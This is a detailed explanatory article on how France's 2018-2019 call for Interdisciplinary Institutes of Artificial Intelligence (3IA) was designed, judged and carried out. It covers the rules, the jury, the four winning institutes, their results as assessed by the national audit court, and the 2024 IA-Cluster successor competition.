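# The French 3IA call: how four interdisciplinary AI institutes were chosen in 2018 and 2019

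## Why France wanted a few AI institutes, and who ran the competition

In July 2018 the French state opened the 3IA call, a competition to choose a few Interdisciplinary Institutes of Artificial Intelligence (*instituts interdisciplinaires d'intelligence artificielle*, or 3IA). Each institute would combine research, teaching and work with companies on a single university or research site. An international jury reduced twelve candidates to four in November 2018. In April 2019 those four, in Grenoble, Nice, Paris and Toulouse, received the 3IA label, an official status that brought a state grant for an initial four years.

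### From the Villani report to the national strategy

The idea came from Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of the National Assembly. The Prime Minister had asked him in September 2017 to prepare a national strategy for AI. His team interviewed 450 people in six months, and 1,600 more took part in a public consultation, according to *Sommet sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Cassard, 2019), an account of the March 2018 event where Villani presented the results.

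In research, Villani's team worried mostly that France trained excellent mathematicians and computer scientists and then lost many of them. Foreign universities had been hiring them away for years, and now Facebook and Google were hiring them in Paris, where both companies were opening or enlarging research centres. A new public researcher, after eight years of higher education, earned about 1.7 times the minimum wage. The people who left would also have taught the next generation, so teaching suffered too, and master's programmes in AI were turning away good students for lack of room.

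The other complaint was that French expertise in AI was scattered across universities, the selective schools known as *grandes écoles*, and national research bodies such as the CNRS (which covers all the sciences), the CEA (originally the atomic energy commission) and Inria (the national institute for computer science and applied mathematics). French research was also weak wherever one discipline had to work with another, or a laboratory with a company. Villani's team asked whether the scattering caused this weakness but left the question open, though much of the case for a few large institutes depends on the answer being yes. The team had a model in Canada, which had just given Montreal and Toronto 40 million Canadian dollars each, and Edmonton 25 million, to build up existing AI institutes.

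Villani therefore proposed four to six interdisciplinary institutes, spread across the country and linked in a national network. They would host well-known researchers on full-time or part-time fellowships, teach, and let companies pay to take part at several levels of membership. An independent international jury would choose the institutes, because he thought only such a jury could make them legitimate.

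President Emmanuel Macron took up the idea on 29 March 2018. Closing a day of debates at the Collège de France, the Paris research institution where Villani had just spoken, he announced a national AI programme coordinated by Inria. Cassard reports that it would have four or five institutes based in university centres, along with individual chairs to attract leading researchers. A chair here means a research position with its own funds for doctoral students, postdocs and equipment. The wider strategy also covered open data, public investment in sectors such as health and transport, and the ethics of AI. Macron promised the strategy more than 1.5 billion euros of public money over his term.

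Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated the AI strategy across ministries, explained the urgency most plainly at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale, whose minutes were published as *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d’intelligence artificielle* (2019). He wanted AI to create economic value in France, and he wanted Europe to keep to its own ethical model. Both aims depended on specialists, who were scarce. He cited an estimate that only 22,000 people with doctorates worldwide could work on AI in 2017, most of them in California, China, New York and London, and all of them very mobile.

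Estimates of how much of the 1.5 billion euros was meant for research differ. Pailhès put it at about 700 million. AFIA (2021), the French AI association, gave nearly the same figure, 45 per cent, for research and higher education together. *La stratégie nationale pour l’intelligence artificielle* (2025), by the Cour des comptes, the national audit court, lists 445 million euros initially planned for research and 128 million for higher education below the doctorate. The state never committed the money for higher education, but it raised the research amount to 588 million, within a total of just under 1.3 billion. The auditors treat these figures as approximate, because the administrations in charge had kept no rigorous record and struggled to reconstruct one. By any of these estimates, the institutes were a fairly small item, with 100 million euros set aside for them up to 2022.

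### What the call kept of Villani's proposal

The competition opened on 25 July 2018, four months after the speech. The ANR's *Instituts interdisciplinaires d’intelligence artificielle* (2018), which set out the rules, kept most of the design in Villani's chapter. Bids required a short file followed by a full one, with the same jury for both, as Villani had recommended to spare everyone useless work. Existing institutions were to lead the bids, which he had wanted so that France did not acquire more research structures. The social sciences were to work alongside computer science, also as he had proposed.

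Villani had asked for at least seven years of support, renewable, but the state offered an initial four. His team had complained that public researchers spent their days applying for grants, with success rates of around 12 per cent in the national calls of 2016 and 2017. Large, long-term funding was meant to let at least some of them stop. The shorter term was probably the most damaging departure from the proposal, and the Cour des comptes later criticised the funding of the research strategy for resting on too short a horizon.

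The institutes also got less freedom than Villani had wanted. He had imagined a few general conditions, and was ready to waive some of them for an institute with a good plan. The call made every requirement mandatory, though the form could vary between institutes. Villani would also have let each site choose its fields of application from existing local strengths. The ANR required at least one field from a list of national priorities (health, transport, defence and security, the environment, the modernisation of public administration) or from a Franco-German list (mechanical engineering and automated industry).

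Villani's team thought civil-service salary scales and purchasing rules would drive away the people France hoped to attract, and proposed that institutes routinely hire and buy through foundations or non-profit associations. The call allowed foundations to join as partners, but only a public university or research body could be the coordinating institution, which led the bid and received the grant. Public staff normally stayed attached to their existing employers. The main simplification that remained was a single negotiator for contracts and intellectual property at each institute. The institutes also could not outbid their rivals. Pailhès told the Assemblée nationale that the new chairs were worth between 250,000 and 1 million euros per researcher, compared with 5 to 20 million for the chairs open to the biggest names in the United States or Canada.

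Villani had also wanted the selection to spread the institutes across regions and subjects, and suggested that the first round might serve mainly for this. But the first-round criteria didn't mention geography, and on subjects the state kept only the option of telling a shortlisted site which fields of application its full project should cover.

### The bodies behind the competition

Frédérique Vidal, the minister for higher education, research and innovation, announced the call with Guillaume Boudy, who headed the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement (SGPI), the office under the Prime Minister that oversees the state's investment programmes. The joint announcement reflected the funding of the grants, which came partly from the ministry's own budget and partly from PIA3, according to the ANR's press release, *Appel à manifestations d’intérêt pour la constitution d’Instituts interdisciplinaires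 d’intelligence artificielle* (2018).

PIA3 is the third *Programme d'investissements d'avenir* ("investments for the future"), a state programme that finances research and innovation. The institutes fell under its priority research programmes, which back targeted research in fields where France might build or keep a leading position and where the economic effect could be large. Using an existing fund let the government announce the institutes and start quickly. But the Cour des comptes noted that money put together from existing funds was not guaranteed to last and was hard to trace afterwards.

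The Agence nationale de la recherche (ANR), the state agency that funds research through competitive calls, ran the competition. It received the bids, checked that they were eligible and set up the international jury. It would also draw up the grant agreements with the winners. The jury assessed and ranked the bids, then reported to a steering committee of state representatives chaired by the research minister. The committee proposed a list, the SGPI gave its opinion, and the Prime Minister made the selection. This procedure was rather heavier than the independent jury in Villani's proposal might suggest.

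Inria's position was more awkward, because it coordinated the network of institutes and, according to the Cour des comptes, had initially led one of the four winning projects, PRAIRIE in Paris. As coordinator of the national research programme in AI, Inria had to run the network once the institutes existed. This meant getting them to share knowledge, starting national projects on neglected topics, connecting them with the rest of the French research community, and preparing common answers to European and international requests. Villani's team had come close to naming Inria for this role. It described the ideal host as a research institute devoted to scientific excellence and technology transfer, which fitted Inria very well, and one member of the team, Marc Schoenauer, was a research director there. The rules gave Inria no part in judging the bids, and none of this shows that it influenced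 the outcome.

The ANR already described Inria as the coordinator in July 2018, but the Cour des comptes dates the appointment to June 2019, after the four institutes had received their label. Perhaps the formal mandate came late. That would fit the auditors' broader finding that more than twenty bodies were directly involved in steering or carrying out the first phase of the strategy, and that their roles were not always defined.

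The July document covered only the first round, a call for expressions of interest (*appel à manifestation d'intérêt*). In this kind of call, candidates submit a short description of what they could do, and the funder invites the best to submit a full project before awarding anything. Here the description could be at most ten pages, excluding annexes, and was due by 28 September 2018. Sites therefore had about nine weeks, including August, to assemble researchers, public partners and companies willing to sign letters of commitment.

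### Four or five sites, and everyone else

The state used the institutes to back a small number of places, "typically 4 to 5" according to the ANR, around which all French AI research was supposed to organise itself. Researchers elsewhere were to have separate individual chairs, which the call mentions in a footnote. The state also added some money to the budget for ordinary research grants, for which every good team in France could compete.

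The argument for concentrating research in a few institutes follows from Villani's diagnosis. A researcher choosing between Paris and Montreal looks for colleagues, students and an international reputation, which thirty scattered teams cannot easily offer. A company would rather deal with one office than with six laboratories. For these reasons, the ANR required each institute to gather its teams on one campus by a stated date, and ruled out an institute "without walls".

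Under the call, each institute would have 100 to 200 staff, so five institutes would have held at most 1,000 people. The Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur counted more than 5,000 AI researchers in France that year in its press kit of 28 November, *Stratégie nationale de recherche en IA* (2018). At least four in five would therefore have worked outside the institutes, and their role depended on what "organise around" meant in practice. Under the call, each institute would serve as a platform for its region, while other parts of the national programme, such as research grants and computing facilities, supported the teams nearby. That is some help to a laboratory in Nice or Toulouse, but it is harder to see what it offered a strong group in a region without an institute.

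In July, the government said that French potential in AI would "organise itself around" the institutes. The November press kit of the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur repeated the sentence almost word for word, but changed the verb to "interact with". The change may have been only tact, since the shortlist was out by then and eight sites had lost, but the new verb was also more accurate. Pailhès told the Assemblée nationale the following year that Sorbonne University, Saclay and Nancy had gone ahead with AI centres using their own money, and counted them as part of the national research network. Saclay's case is a little ironic, because Villani's team had singled out its data science institute, DATAIA, as already having nearly everything a 3IA would need.

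### What counted as artificial intelligence

A competition for AI institutes needs a definition of AI, because without one any computer science department in the country could apply. The ANR divided the field into three parts.

*Core AI* covers research on the central methods: algorithms for machine learning, artificial evolution and optimisation, reasoning with symbols, and the links with cognitive science. A new way of training a neural network would belong here. *Integration of AI* covers subjects that combine several of these methods in a working system, such as robotics, where a machine has to perceive, plan and move. It also covers computer vision, language processing, data science, systems of interacting agents, human-machine interfaces and specialised hardware. *Applications of AI* means joint research with specialists in another field, above all the national plan's priorities of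 health, transport, the environment, and security and defence. Work with hospital doctors on reading medical scans would be an example.

The boundaries of the call's AI core are partly a matter of convention. The call placed optimisation for AI in the core, whereas IVADO, the Montreal data institute that Villani's team had studied, listed optimisation as a separate field from AI. Including symbolic reasoning was less arbitrary. Machine learning dominated the field in 2018, and Villani had warned against putting all the money into it, partly because the large American companies were already doing so and partly because the next advance might come from an area that had gone out of fashion.

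The definitions mattered to the candidates because an institute needed research of a high international level in all three parts. At least on paper, this excluded a group of strong theorists with no partners in medicine or transport, or a teaching hospital with plenty of data whose engineers only used methods that others had invented.

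## What an institute had to provide in research, training and work with companies

Institutes had to offer strong research in all three parts of AI. The ANR also told candidates how to organise their researchers, where to house them, how many students to train and how to deal with companies. The agency then issued a short clarification note, *Précisions sur l’appel à manifestations d’intérêt 3IA* (2018), presumably because candidates had asked what some of this meant. Some of the answers in it changed the terms considerably, above all the one on who could pay for training.

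### Chairs and the people around them

The chair holders and their teams formed the scientific core of each institute. The institute proposed the holders, the international jury approved them, and the institute then had to give them substantial resources of their own. The jury considered a first group of chairs with the full project and would then consider new names every six months.

The ANR wrote that excellence came first in choosing chair holders, but candidates could be local and junior, and could work outside core AI if their subject fitted the institute's programme. Villani had talked of well-known researchers, but the looser rule was realistic. Every site had to attach to its first file the CVs of researchers of high international level who promised to apply for a chair, and the jury would judge the science partly by that list. Sites had nine weeks to find the names, so they would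 mostly turn to people who already worked there.

An institute could spend part of its budget on projects by other nearby teams, especially to bring disciplines together. The call limited this to a minority share, and the clarification note set the ceiling at 25 per cent. Laboratories without a chair could therefore compete only for this share.

Public researchers who joined had to give the institute either half or all of their working time, so a site couldn't list well-known researchers who would rarely take part. The 100 to 200 people in an institute would also include a technical team for software, platforms and data. The management had to include at least one scientist of indisputable international reputation, who could also be the director.

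The ANR confirmed that its list of application fields was closed, but an institute that had its one field from the list could also work with many other disciplines. The call mentioned law, education, economics and sport. A significant share of the research had to be interdisciplinary. The ANR also expected researchers to spot new developments in AI, understand what lay behind them and quickly bring them into their programme, though this seems hard for a jury to check.

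### One place, with room for a hospital

The single-campus requirement was a problem for applied work, since research on medical scans needs a hospital and research on crops needs fields. The ANR therefore allowed separate campuses within one metropolitan area if the site could justify them. Teams in core AI and integration could share one campus while the application teams worked at a hospital, a defence research centre, an industrial hall or an agricultural station. The institute still needed one place that represented it and would eventually house the chair holders' research.

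Paris could hardly have bid without this exception. Its institute, PRAIRIE, brought together the CNRS, Inria, the Institut Pasteur and two universities, according to the four institutes' joint press file, *Premier bilan du réseau des 3IA* (Université Côte d'Azur, 2021). PRAIRIE later joined PariSanté Campus, a centre for digital health. In Toulouse, Airbus engineers were due to work beside the chair holders in the B612 building.

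The ANR made no such concession to networks of sites in different cities, which it declared inadmissible. This hurt places whose strengths lay in two medium-sized universities rather than one large one. The state later reversed this position. The Cour des comptes lists a joint project of the universities of Lorraine and Strasbourg, which the 2018 rule would have excluded, among the nine centres that received the successor label, IA-Cluster, in 2024.

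### Twice as many students, without the grant

Each institute had to present a plan to at least double the number of students it trained in AI at bachelor's, master's and doctoral level. The plan had to include full degrees, and also single modules, semesters or years of AI for students of other subjects. The ANR set no deadline or starting year for the doubling. It also didn't define who counted as an AI student, so a biology student who took one module could apparently count as much as a doctoral student in machine learning.

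Institutes had to let students take the bachelor's and master's courses on a work-study basis (*alternance*), dividing their time between classes and an employer. They also had to offer continuing education for professionals who wanted to move into AI. Chair holders had to teach, which addressed Villani's worry that France was losing its future teachers along with its researchers.

In a later clarification note, the ANR specified that only contributions from public institutions and, for continuing education, from companies could pay for training. The state grant could support a chair holder's doctoral students, because they did research, but it couldn't pay a lecturer to teach a new master's course. So the state required universities to double their student numbers and left them to find the money. The restriction may have existed because much of the grant came from a fund for research programmes.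 It favoured rearranging existing courses or adding a module, which costs much less than hiring new permanent lecturers.

### Companies and start-ups

Companies could take part in almost any way. The ANR listed donations, joint laboratories, one-to-one partnerships, shared programmes with access to software or data, technology transfer and joint teaching. Companies could not receive any of the grant. They had to provide part of the budget, and each letter of commitment had to state an amount.

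The more demanding rules were meant to speed up agreements with companies. A French laboratory often has several parent institutions, and a company may have to satisfy all of them before work begins. The laboratory of Éric Gaussier, who became scientific director of MIAI, the Grenoble institute, had four: the CNRS, Inria, Université Grenoble Alpes and Grenoble INP (CNRS, 2019). The call therefore required a single agent for intellectual property and contracts, and model contracts before an institute opened. The ANR later allowed companies to sign with any of the public partners, provided the money remained traceable, so a company might negotiate with one office and sign with another.

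The clarification note also covered the IRTs (*instituts de recherche technologique*), existing centres where public and industrial researchers work together. An IRT could join an institute and host a chair, but the same company contribution couldn't count for both. This was relevant to Toulouse, which had its own IRT, Saint Exupéry.

Each institute also needed a start-up programme, or a working link with an existing one, and an "ambitious" target for the number of new companies. The ANR let candidates set the target themselves, and the call included no penalty for missing it, so they had reason to aim high.

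### How the four sites answered

All four winners named health as a field of application when the government announced the results in April 2019. The CNRS listed their hosts and fields as follows.

| Institute | Host | Application fields |
|---|---|---|
| MIAI, Grenoble | Université Grenoble Alpes | Health, environment, energy |
| 3IA Côte d'Azur, Nice | Université Côte d'Azur | Health, regional development |
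| PRAIRIE, Paris | Inria | Health, transport, environment |
| ANITI, Toulouse | Federal University of Toulouse Midi-Pyrénées | Aeronautics, transport, environment, health |

Grenoble and Nice met the condition because health was on the closed list, although energy and regional development were not. Defence and the modernisation of public administration, both national priorities, are not in the table.

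Grenoble's plan followed the call closely. Gaussier described its two themes on the website of MIAI Cluster, the institute's successor. The first, "Future AI systems", covered learning and reasoning, hardware, and perception and interaction, which roughly matches core AI and its integration. The second, "AI for human beings and the environment", covered health, energy, industry and the place of AI in society. Computer scientists and mathematicians would work with seismologists, doctors, sociologists, lawyers and philosophers.

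MIAI began with 55 companies, of which 23 were large, 21 small or medium-sized and 11 start-ups. Together they contributed 5.8 million euros a year, an average of about 105,000 euros per company, which is roughly the cost of one or two researchers. By the end of 2021 the institute had more than 70 private partners and more than 100 joint projects.

Université Grenoble Alpes had 700 students in AI, and MIAI proposed to double the number of students and professionals within five years. It planned new courses, particularly work-study ones, and a certificate in two versions, "Core AI" and "AI Applications". The certificate suited the funding rule because it offered a recognised qualification without requiring a whole new degree.

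The joint press file from Université Côte d’Azur describes how each of the other sites worked with companies. Nice hired a pool of engineers to build prototypes for firms. According to a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale, Nice's contracts with industry were worth 14.52 million euros. Paris formed a club of industrial partners, much as the call had suggested, and set up working groups on driverless cars and digital health. Toulouse had around thirty private partners and combined machine learning with logical reasoning to develop AI reliable enough for aircraft and other critical uses.

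### What the institutes delivered

The institutes created about 150 chairs. The Cour des comptes counts 48 in Paris, 47 in Nice, 31 in Grenoble and 24 in Toulouse. Only 8 per cent of them, about twelve, were international. This is a poor result for a policy prompted by the loss of researchers to foreign universities and companies, and the auditors concluded that efforts to attract AI researchers from abroad had fallen short. Some of the people they consulted blamed salaries and the lack of help with settling in. But the rules had welcomed local candidates, and a chair that keeps a good researcher in Toulouse also serves the policy, a benefit that the number of international chairs does not measure.

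Inria estimated that over four years the network brought together more than 500 researchers, funded nearly 500 doctoral students and postdocs, and trained more than 13,000 people a year. The network's totals on ANITI's website are similar: 149 chairs, more than 550 researchers, 450 doctoral students and 14,000 people trained a year. This agreement does little to confirm the figures, because Inria coordinated the network and probably relied on the institutes' reports.

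I would not lean on the training total in any case — the institutes seem to have counted different things.

Toulouse reported nearly 3,400 students in late 2021, and Grenoble was aiming for 1,400 graduates. Paris and Nice would have had to account for more than 8,000 people between them to reach 13,000, unless the total also included short courses and continuing education, which seems more likely.

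Growth in student numbers is a little easier to judge. Two years after the label, the joint press file from Université Côte d'Azur reported an increase of 33 per cent in Nice and 70 per cent in Toulouse, where numbers in core AI and integration had doubled. News Tank's *IA Cluster de Paris a Nice les premiers projets laureats detailles* (2024) reported that ANITI had doubled the number of people trained overall. Grenoble said in 2021 that it had already passed its goal, partly by redefining existing courses, so some of the students counted as new may have been on courses that already existed.

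Start-ups are even harder to count. The Cour des comptes found that the four institutes had proposed six start-up projects, half of which became companies. MIAI Cluster claims 17 start-ups since 2019 for Grenoble alone. The Grenoble count ends later and may include any company linked to the institute.

In November 2025 the Cour des comptes found that the state had not carried out the higher-education part of the strategy's first phase, though the same report cites Inria's figure of 13,000 people trained a year. Both can be true because the higher-education part had its own budget of 128 million euros, which the state planned but never committed. The institutes had to provide training as a condition of their research grants, but the grants couldn't pay for it, so universities and companies had to. The auditors were also considering schools, continuing education and degrees in every subject,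 which four sites could not have transformed on their own. And some of the 13,000 would have studied AI anyway, since universities such as Grenoble's taught it before the institutes existed.

In December 2021 the state announced a separate training programme, *Compétences et métiers d'avenir* ("skills and jobs of the future"), with 200 million euros for AI. The 3IA institutes led four of its projects, which makes Grenoble's success harder to explain. A May 2024 press report on the website of Loria, a computer science laboratory in Nancy, credits the doubling of student numbers to EFELIA MIAI, the Grenoble branch of the new training effort. Yet MIAI had announced that it had passed its target in December 2021, before the programme committed its first funding in June 2022.

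For the nine IA-Clusters, training became a central aim with much larger numbers, as the Cour des comptes sets out.

| Level | People trained in 2023 | Target for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 9,000 | 34,000 |
| Master's | 21,000 | 45,000 |
| Doctorate | 2,200 | 3,600 |
| Continuing education | 7,000 | 19,000 |
| Total | 39,200 | 101,600 |

Bachelor's students make up the largest part of the planned increase. Their number would almost quadruple, while the number of doctoral students would grow by about two thirds. The ANR scheduled the first measurement of results for 2026. The auditors questioned how long any gains would last, because the grants mainly fund temporary contracts and hourly teaching, while new degrees need permanent lecturers.

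## How the jury reduced twelve candidates to four

Twelve sites bid for the label, according to Inria's *Programme national de recherche en IA* (2019), a slide presentation from the national programme's coordinator. The ANR and the government announced only the four that went through, so most public information about the selection concerns the rules, the jury and the winners.

### From a ten-page file to the Prime Minister

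Each site wrote its file in English, with ten pages to cover its research themes, its plans for training and for companies, an estimated budget, and how it would carry out the work. An annex contained the researchers' CVs, with each person's main publications from the previous three years. The ANR set a later deadline of 12 October for signed letters of commitment from partner institutions and companies, so a site could file its scientific case in September while still settling amounts with its partners.

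The ANR first checked that each file was complete, signed and on time, that an existing university or research body was leading the bid, and that the project matched the call. This last check allowed the agency to turn away a network spread over several cities before the jury read a word of its plan. The jury then assessed the admissible files on eight criteria:

- coverage of the different areas of AI
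- coherence of the scientific strategy
- number of researchers of high international level
- scientific output
- viability of the principles for carrying out the overall strategy
- viability of the plans for equipment, training and work with companies
- commitments of the partners
- adequacy of the budget, especially in view of what the partners had promised to pay

The call gave no weights for these criteria, so jurors could disagree about whether publications or the budget mattered most and still follow it. The jury ranked the bids and wrote a report, which had to assess each bid, list the sites that could advance, and explain the weaknesses of the others. The Prime Minister decided on the shortlist after the steering committee and the SGPI had given their views.

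The competition ran a little late, mostly in the second round.

| Step | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| First files due | 28 September 2018 | 28 September 2018 |
| Shortlist | End of October 2018 | 6 November 2018 |
| Full projects due | 3 December 2018 or 30 April 2019 | 19 February 2019 |
| Jury hearings | No date in the call | 11 April 2019 |
| Label announced | No date in the call | 24 April 2019 |

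The call had offered shortlisted sites two filing dates, presumably so that the readiest could start early. The first would have left them less than four weeks after the shortlist came out. By the end of November the Ministère de l'Enseignement supérieur was giving a single deadline, the end of January, and that slipped too. The jury heard all four sites on one day in April, and the government announced the result thirteen days later. (ANITI's *General Overview*, a slide presentation, dates the decision to 26 April.)

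### Thirteen jurors from abroad

Aude Billard, a professor at EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, chaired the jury. Six of its thirteen members worked in the United States and one each in Switzerland, Germany, Israel, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea, according to ANR's *Jury*. The members included well-known machine learning specialists such as Michael Jordan of Berkeley and Regina Barzilay of MIT. Another member, Ran Balicer, came from the research institute of Clalit, an Israeli health organisation.

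None of the thirteen jurors was listed with a French institution. This kept the candidates' colleagues and local rivals off the jury, since most senior AI researchers in France would have had some tie to one of the twelve bids. The drawback was that a professor in South Korea or California probably knew the best French researchers through their papers but much less about how French universities work.

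Three jurors were also listed with a company: Kate Crawford (Microsoft), Fei-Fei Li (Google) and Joëlle Pineau (Facebook). All three companies were among the Paris bid's sixteen industrial backers, according to *Paris-based "PRAIRIE" project selected as an Interdisciplinary Institute of Artificial Intelligence (3IA)*, an announcement by Institut Pasteur, one of the bid's partners. The companies could not receive any of the grant, but they had an interest in a strong institute close to their Paris laboratories. Such ties were hard to avoid in 2018, when the large technology companies employed many leading academics part-time.

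The call required everyone involved in assessing a bid to follow the ANR's code of ethics, especially its provisions on confidentiality and conflicts of interest. There seems to be no public record of how the agency applied them, such as whether a juror declared a tie to a bidder or left the room while the others discussed the Paris bid. The ANR may well have handled this properly, but outsiders cannot check.

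### A second round without losers

The jury gave an A+ to PRAIRIE in Paris and ANITI in Toulouse, and an A to MIAI in Grenoble and 3IA Côte d'Azur in Nice. ANR's *Liste des projets proposés pour la seconde phase* lists these grades, the project leaders and their institutions, but nothing else about the jury's opinion. According to the call, the jury's final report was to be published on the agency's website, but it doesn't seem to have appeared there.

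For the second round, each of the four sites wrote a full scientific project, with a roadmap, the resources each partner would commit, and indicators with target values. The sites also proposed their first chairs. After the hearings, the jury recommended all four for the label and advised each on which specialities and themes to favour, according to the French government's *Lancement de 4 Instituts Interdisciplinaires d’Intelligence Artificielle (3IA)* (2019).

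The second round eliminated none of the four shortlisted sites. Rejecting one would have been awkward because the state wanted four or five institutes, and the ministry had already said in November that the ANR would tell each site the maximum grant it could expect. The jury could still ask for improvements, but the decisive choice was the November 2018 shortlist, which the jury had prepared from ten-page files and their annexes. Research Professional News reported the shortlist at the time as the final choice of institutes, although the second round was still to come.

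The jury had more influence over the chairs. Pailhès, the national AI coordinator, told the Assemblée nationale that the jury judged both the projects and the content of the chairs, and that the institutes revised some of the chairs after their selection. The final list came out of discussions among the jury, the project leaders, the ANR, the ministry and Inria. Inria coordinated the national programme and also hosted PRAIRIE, so it helped settle the chairs of its own institute as well as those of the other three.

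### The eight other bids

Only two of the eight rejected bids are well documented. One was humAIn, from the universities of Lille and Artois, the CNRS and Inria, so Inria had partners on the losing side as well. The bid's partners responded the day after the shortlist in Université de Lille's *Les Hauts-de-France restent mobilisés autour de l’intelligence artificielle* (2018). They called the process extremely competitive and insisted that the result did not cast doubt on the region's potential. They said they would keep humAIn going as a regional federation, working on AI systems that people can understand and accept. They even kept the aim of doubling the number of AI students, which the call had imposed on winners.

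The other was DATAIA, the data science and AI institute of Université Paris-Saclay, south of Paris. It had grown out of an earlier state competition, the call for Convergence Institutes (Université Paris-Saclay, 2021). Villani's team had praised it as almost a finished 3IA, so its rejection was the surprise of the first round.

The remaining six are harder to identify. The Marseille news site Gomet’ (2018) reported that Aix-Marseille University announced within hours of the call that it was preparing a regional bid, but that doesn't show it filed one. AfIA's *Bulletin No 113* (2021) presents the main AI sites outside the four institutes, including Rennes, the Grand-Est region in the north-east and Sorbonne University's centre, SCAI. Some of these were probably candidates in 2018. The bulletin also has a chapter on humAIn, so the Lille federation was still active almost three years after its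 bid failed.

### Chairs and doctoral contracts for everyone else

Six days after the four institutes received their label, the ANR opened a call for individual chairs that excluded them. A second call, for doctoral contracts, was also reserved for the rest of the country. The government set aside about 20 million euros for each call.

ANR's *Chaires de recherche et d'enseignement en intelligence artificielle* (2019) sets out the rules for the chairs. A researcher of any nationality could apply with a French laboratory as host, provided that neither belonged to a 3IA. The holder had to spend at least half their time on the chair and also teach. The ANR offered 400,000 to 600,000 euros over four years, and the host or another funder had to provide at least as much. The salaries of permanent staff counted towards this contribution, so a university could cover much of it with salaries it was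 already paying.

The ministry said in November 2018 that the 3IA jury would choose these chairs too. The ANR instead used a separate committee. Two members read each application and scored it from 0 to 5 on six criteria, the first of which was the quality of the candidate. Applicants could not sit on the committee.

Researchers submitted 173 applications for 34 planned chairs, according to a 2019 newsletter of the national programme that Inria coordinated. "Machine learning" appeared 100 times among the applications' keywords and "symbolic" 8 times, which suggests that the narrowing Villani had warned about was well under way. Industrial partners provided only a quarter of the co-financing. The ANR funded 43 chairs, according to Frédéric Precioso, its scientific lead for AI, in the minutes of a hearing (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de Mme Martine Garnier*, 2021).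 The AfIA bulletin lists 41. By either count, about one application in four succeeded, roughly twice the rate in the ANR's ordinary calls of 2016 and 2017.

The odds were better still for doctoral programmes. Precioso reported that 22 of the 29 proposals submitted by institutions won funding. According to the newsletter, there were 30 proposals, which together requested 457 doctoral contracts, while the ANR planned to co-finance 200. The Cour des comptes reports that about 300 contracts were signed, along with about 100 theses carried out with companies. One of the programmes was UDOPIA, which started in 2020 and was managed with help from DATAIA, according to Université Paris-Saclay (2021).

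Precioso told the deputies that the chairs and doctoral contracts were extending the network across the country. But the auditors found that a large part of the 43 chairs had gone to initiatives such as DATAIA, SCAI and Hi! PARIS, a centre run by the Institut Polytechnique de Paris and the business school HEC. All three are in or near Paris. The funding for institutions without a 3IA therefore gave a good deal of support to large ones, including Paris-Saclay.

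### Did the jury overlook Paris-Saclay's strength?

In November 2025 the Cour des comptes criticised how the jury had chosen. The auditors argued that the jury had looked more at the qualities of the projects than at the structural strengths of the institutions, whereas a private investment fund would have done the reverse. They said this may have led it to exclude major universities such as Paris-Saclay.

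The published criteria only partly support this. The first round was supposed to identify sites with enough potential, and two of the eight criteria, the number of high-level researchers and their output, measure strength fairly directly. The partners' commitments also measure it to some extent. Guillaume Boudy, the head of the SGPI, defended the result in April 2019 by saying that the state was concentrating its money on the sites that the jury had found the most advanced, the most visible and the furthest along in their strategies. Being advanced and visible are qualities of a site more than of a plan.

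The jury judged a site's strength mostly from its file, which included a list of researchers who had promised to apply for a chair. If a university had 200 good AI researchers and named 30 of them, the other 170 might have made little difference. The criteria on strategy, planning and budget all favoured a well-prepared project, which a very large university with many schools and laboratories may find harder to produce in nine weeks than a smaller site whose members agree on their goals. The auditors' account of what the jury weighed is therefore plausible.

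It may not explain the rejection of Paris-Saclay. The ANR published no grades for the eight losing bids, so Paris-Saclay could have placed anywhere from fifth to twelfth. It is also unclear who decided to choose only four when the call allowed for five, since the jury only made recommendations, and the steering committee and the Prime Minister considered the bids after it. The jury's report on each rejected bid would probably settle the question.

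The comparison with an investment fund still has some merit. A fund examines the organisation closely because it expects the plan to change, and plans in AI change quickly. The auditors add that the themes chosen in 2018 risked becoming obsolete because the institutes did not get properly under way until 2021. That date seems late, since Precioso said that all four were operating by September 2019, although they did not finalise their agreements with the state until July 2020. Even a prompt start would not have protected a 2018 research plan from the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022. But a contest decided mainly by institutional strength would have favoured the universities that least needed the help and given a smaller site like Nice very little chance.

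### How the state chose the IA-Clusters

The state could judge Paris-Saclay again when it opened the IA-Cluster call on 15 June 2023. This time the ANR published a full description of the procedure in *IA Cluster*.

The four existing 3IA institutes submitted full bids directly. Other applicants first sent a letter of intent, which a committee of state representatives and the chairs of the evaluation committee screened without hearings. Of the sixteen letters, fourteen were admissible, and eight full bids followed. Including those from the four existing institutes, there were twelve full bids, the same as the number of candidates in the original 3IA call.

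Sixteen evaluators judged the full bids. Their co-chairs were Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had served on the 3IA jury, and Antoine Bordes, a vice-president of the defence company Helsing. Five others from the earlier jury returned: Elisabeth André, Ran Balicer, Andrew Blake, Martial Hébert and Hideaki Takeda. The biggest change was that nine of the sixteen worked in France, at universities and at companies such as Thales and Owkin. The ANR had also looked for expertise in education, in keeping with the new call's emphasis on training.

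A committee with so many French members knew the institutions better but was also more likely to have ties to them. Sophie Kennel, for instance, was a vice-president of the University of Strasbourg, a partner in one of the bids. The ANR barred members with a conflict of interest from seeing the file and required them to leave during the discussion. The agency reports that it applied this rule to everyone, including the co-chairs, at every stage, but it doesn't name the members who left.

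Three evaluators wrote separate reports on each bid. The committee then sent every site eight questions, four of them the same for all, and heard each for 75 minutes. It graded the bids from A to C in nine areas. The first was the consortium, including its critical mass in AI and international visibility, so institutional strength now received its own grade.

The committee could also ask a site to resize its project and come back, and it asked two of the 3IA and two of the newcomers to do so. It rejected three newcomers outright. Near the end, the state cut the budget and added another round of checks, which delayed the final recommendations until 23 April 2024. Macron announced the winners on 21 May, as Université Paris-Saclay's *L’Institut DATAIA labellisé « IA-Cluster »* (2024) records, and the Prime Minister signed the decision in November. This competition took eleven months from the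 call to the announcement, compared with nine for the 3IA competition.

Nine of the twelve full bids succeeded. All four 3IA kept their place, and the newcomers were Paris-Saclay's DATAIA, Hi! PARIS, Sorbonne University's PostGenAI@Paris, ENACT in Lorraine and Strasbourg, and SequoIA in Rennes. Paris-Saclay's success doesn't prove that the first jury was wrong about it, because the university had had five more years to prepare, with ANR money for chairs and doctoral students, and faced better odds than in 2018, when only a third of the candidates succeeded. The ANR sent the evaluators' reports to the bidders but did not publish them, and it did not name the three rejected bids in its account.

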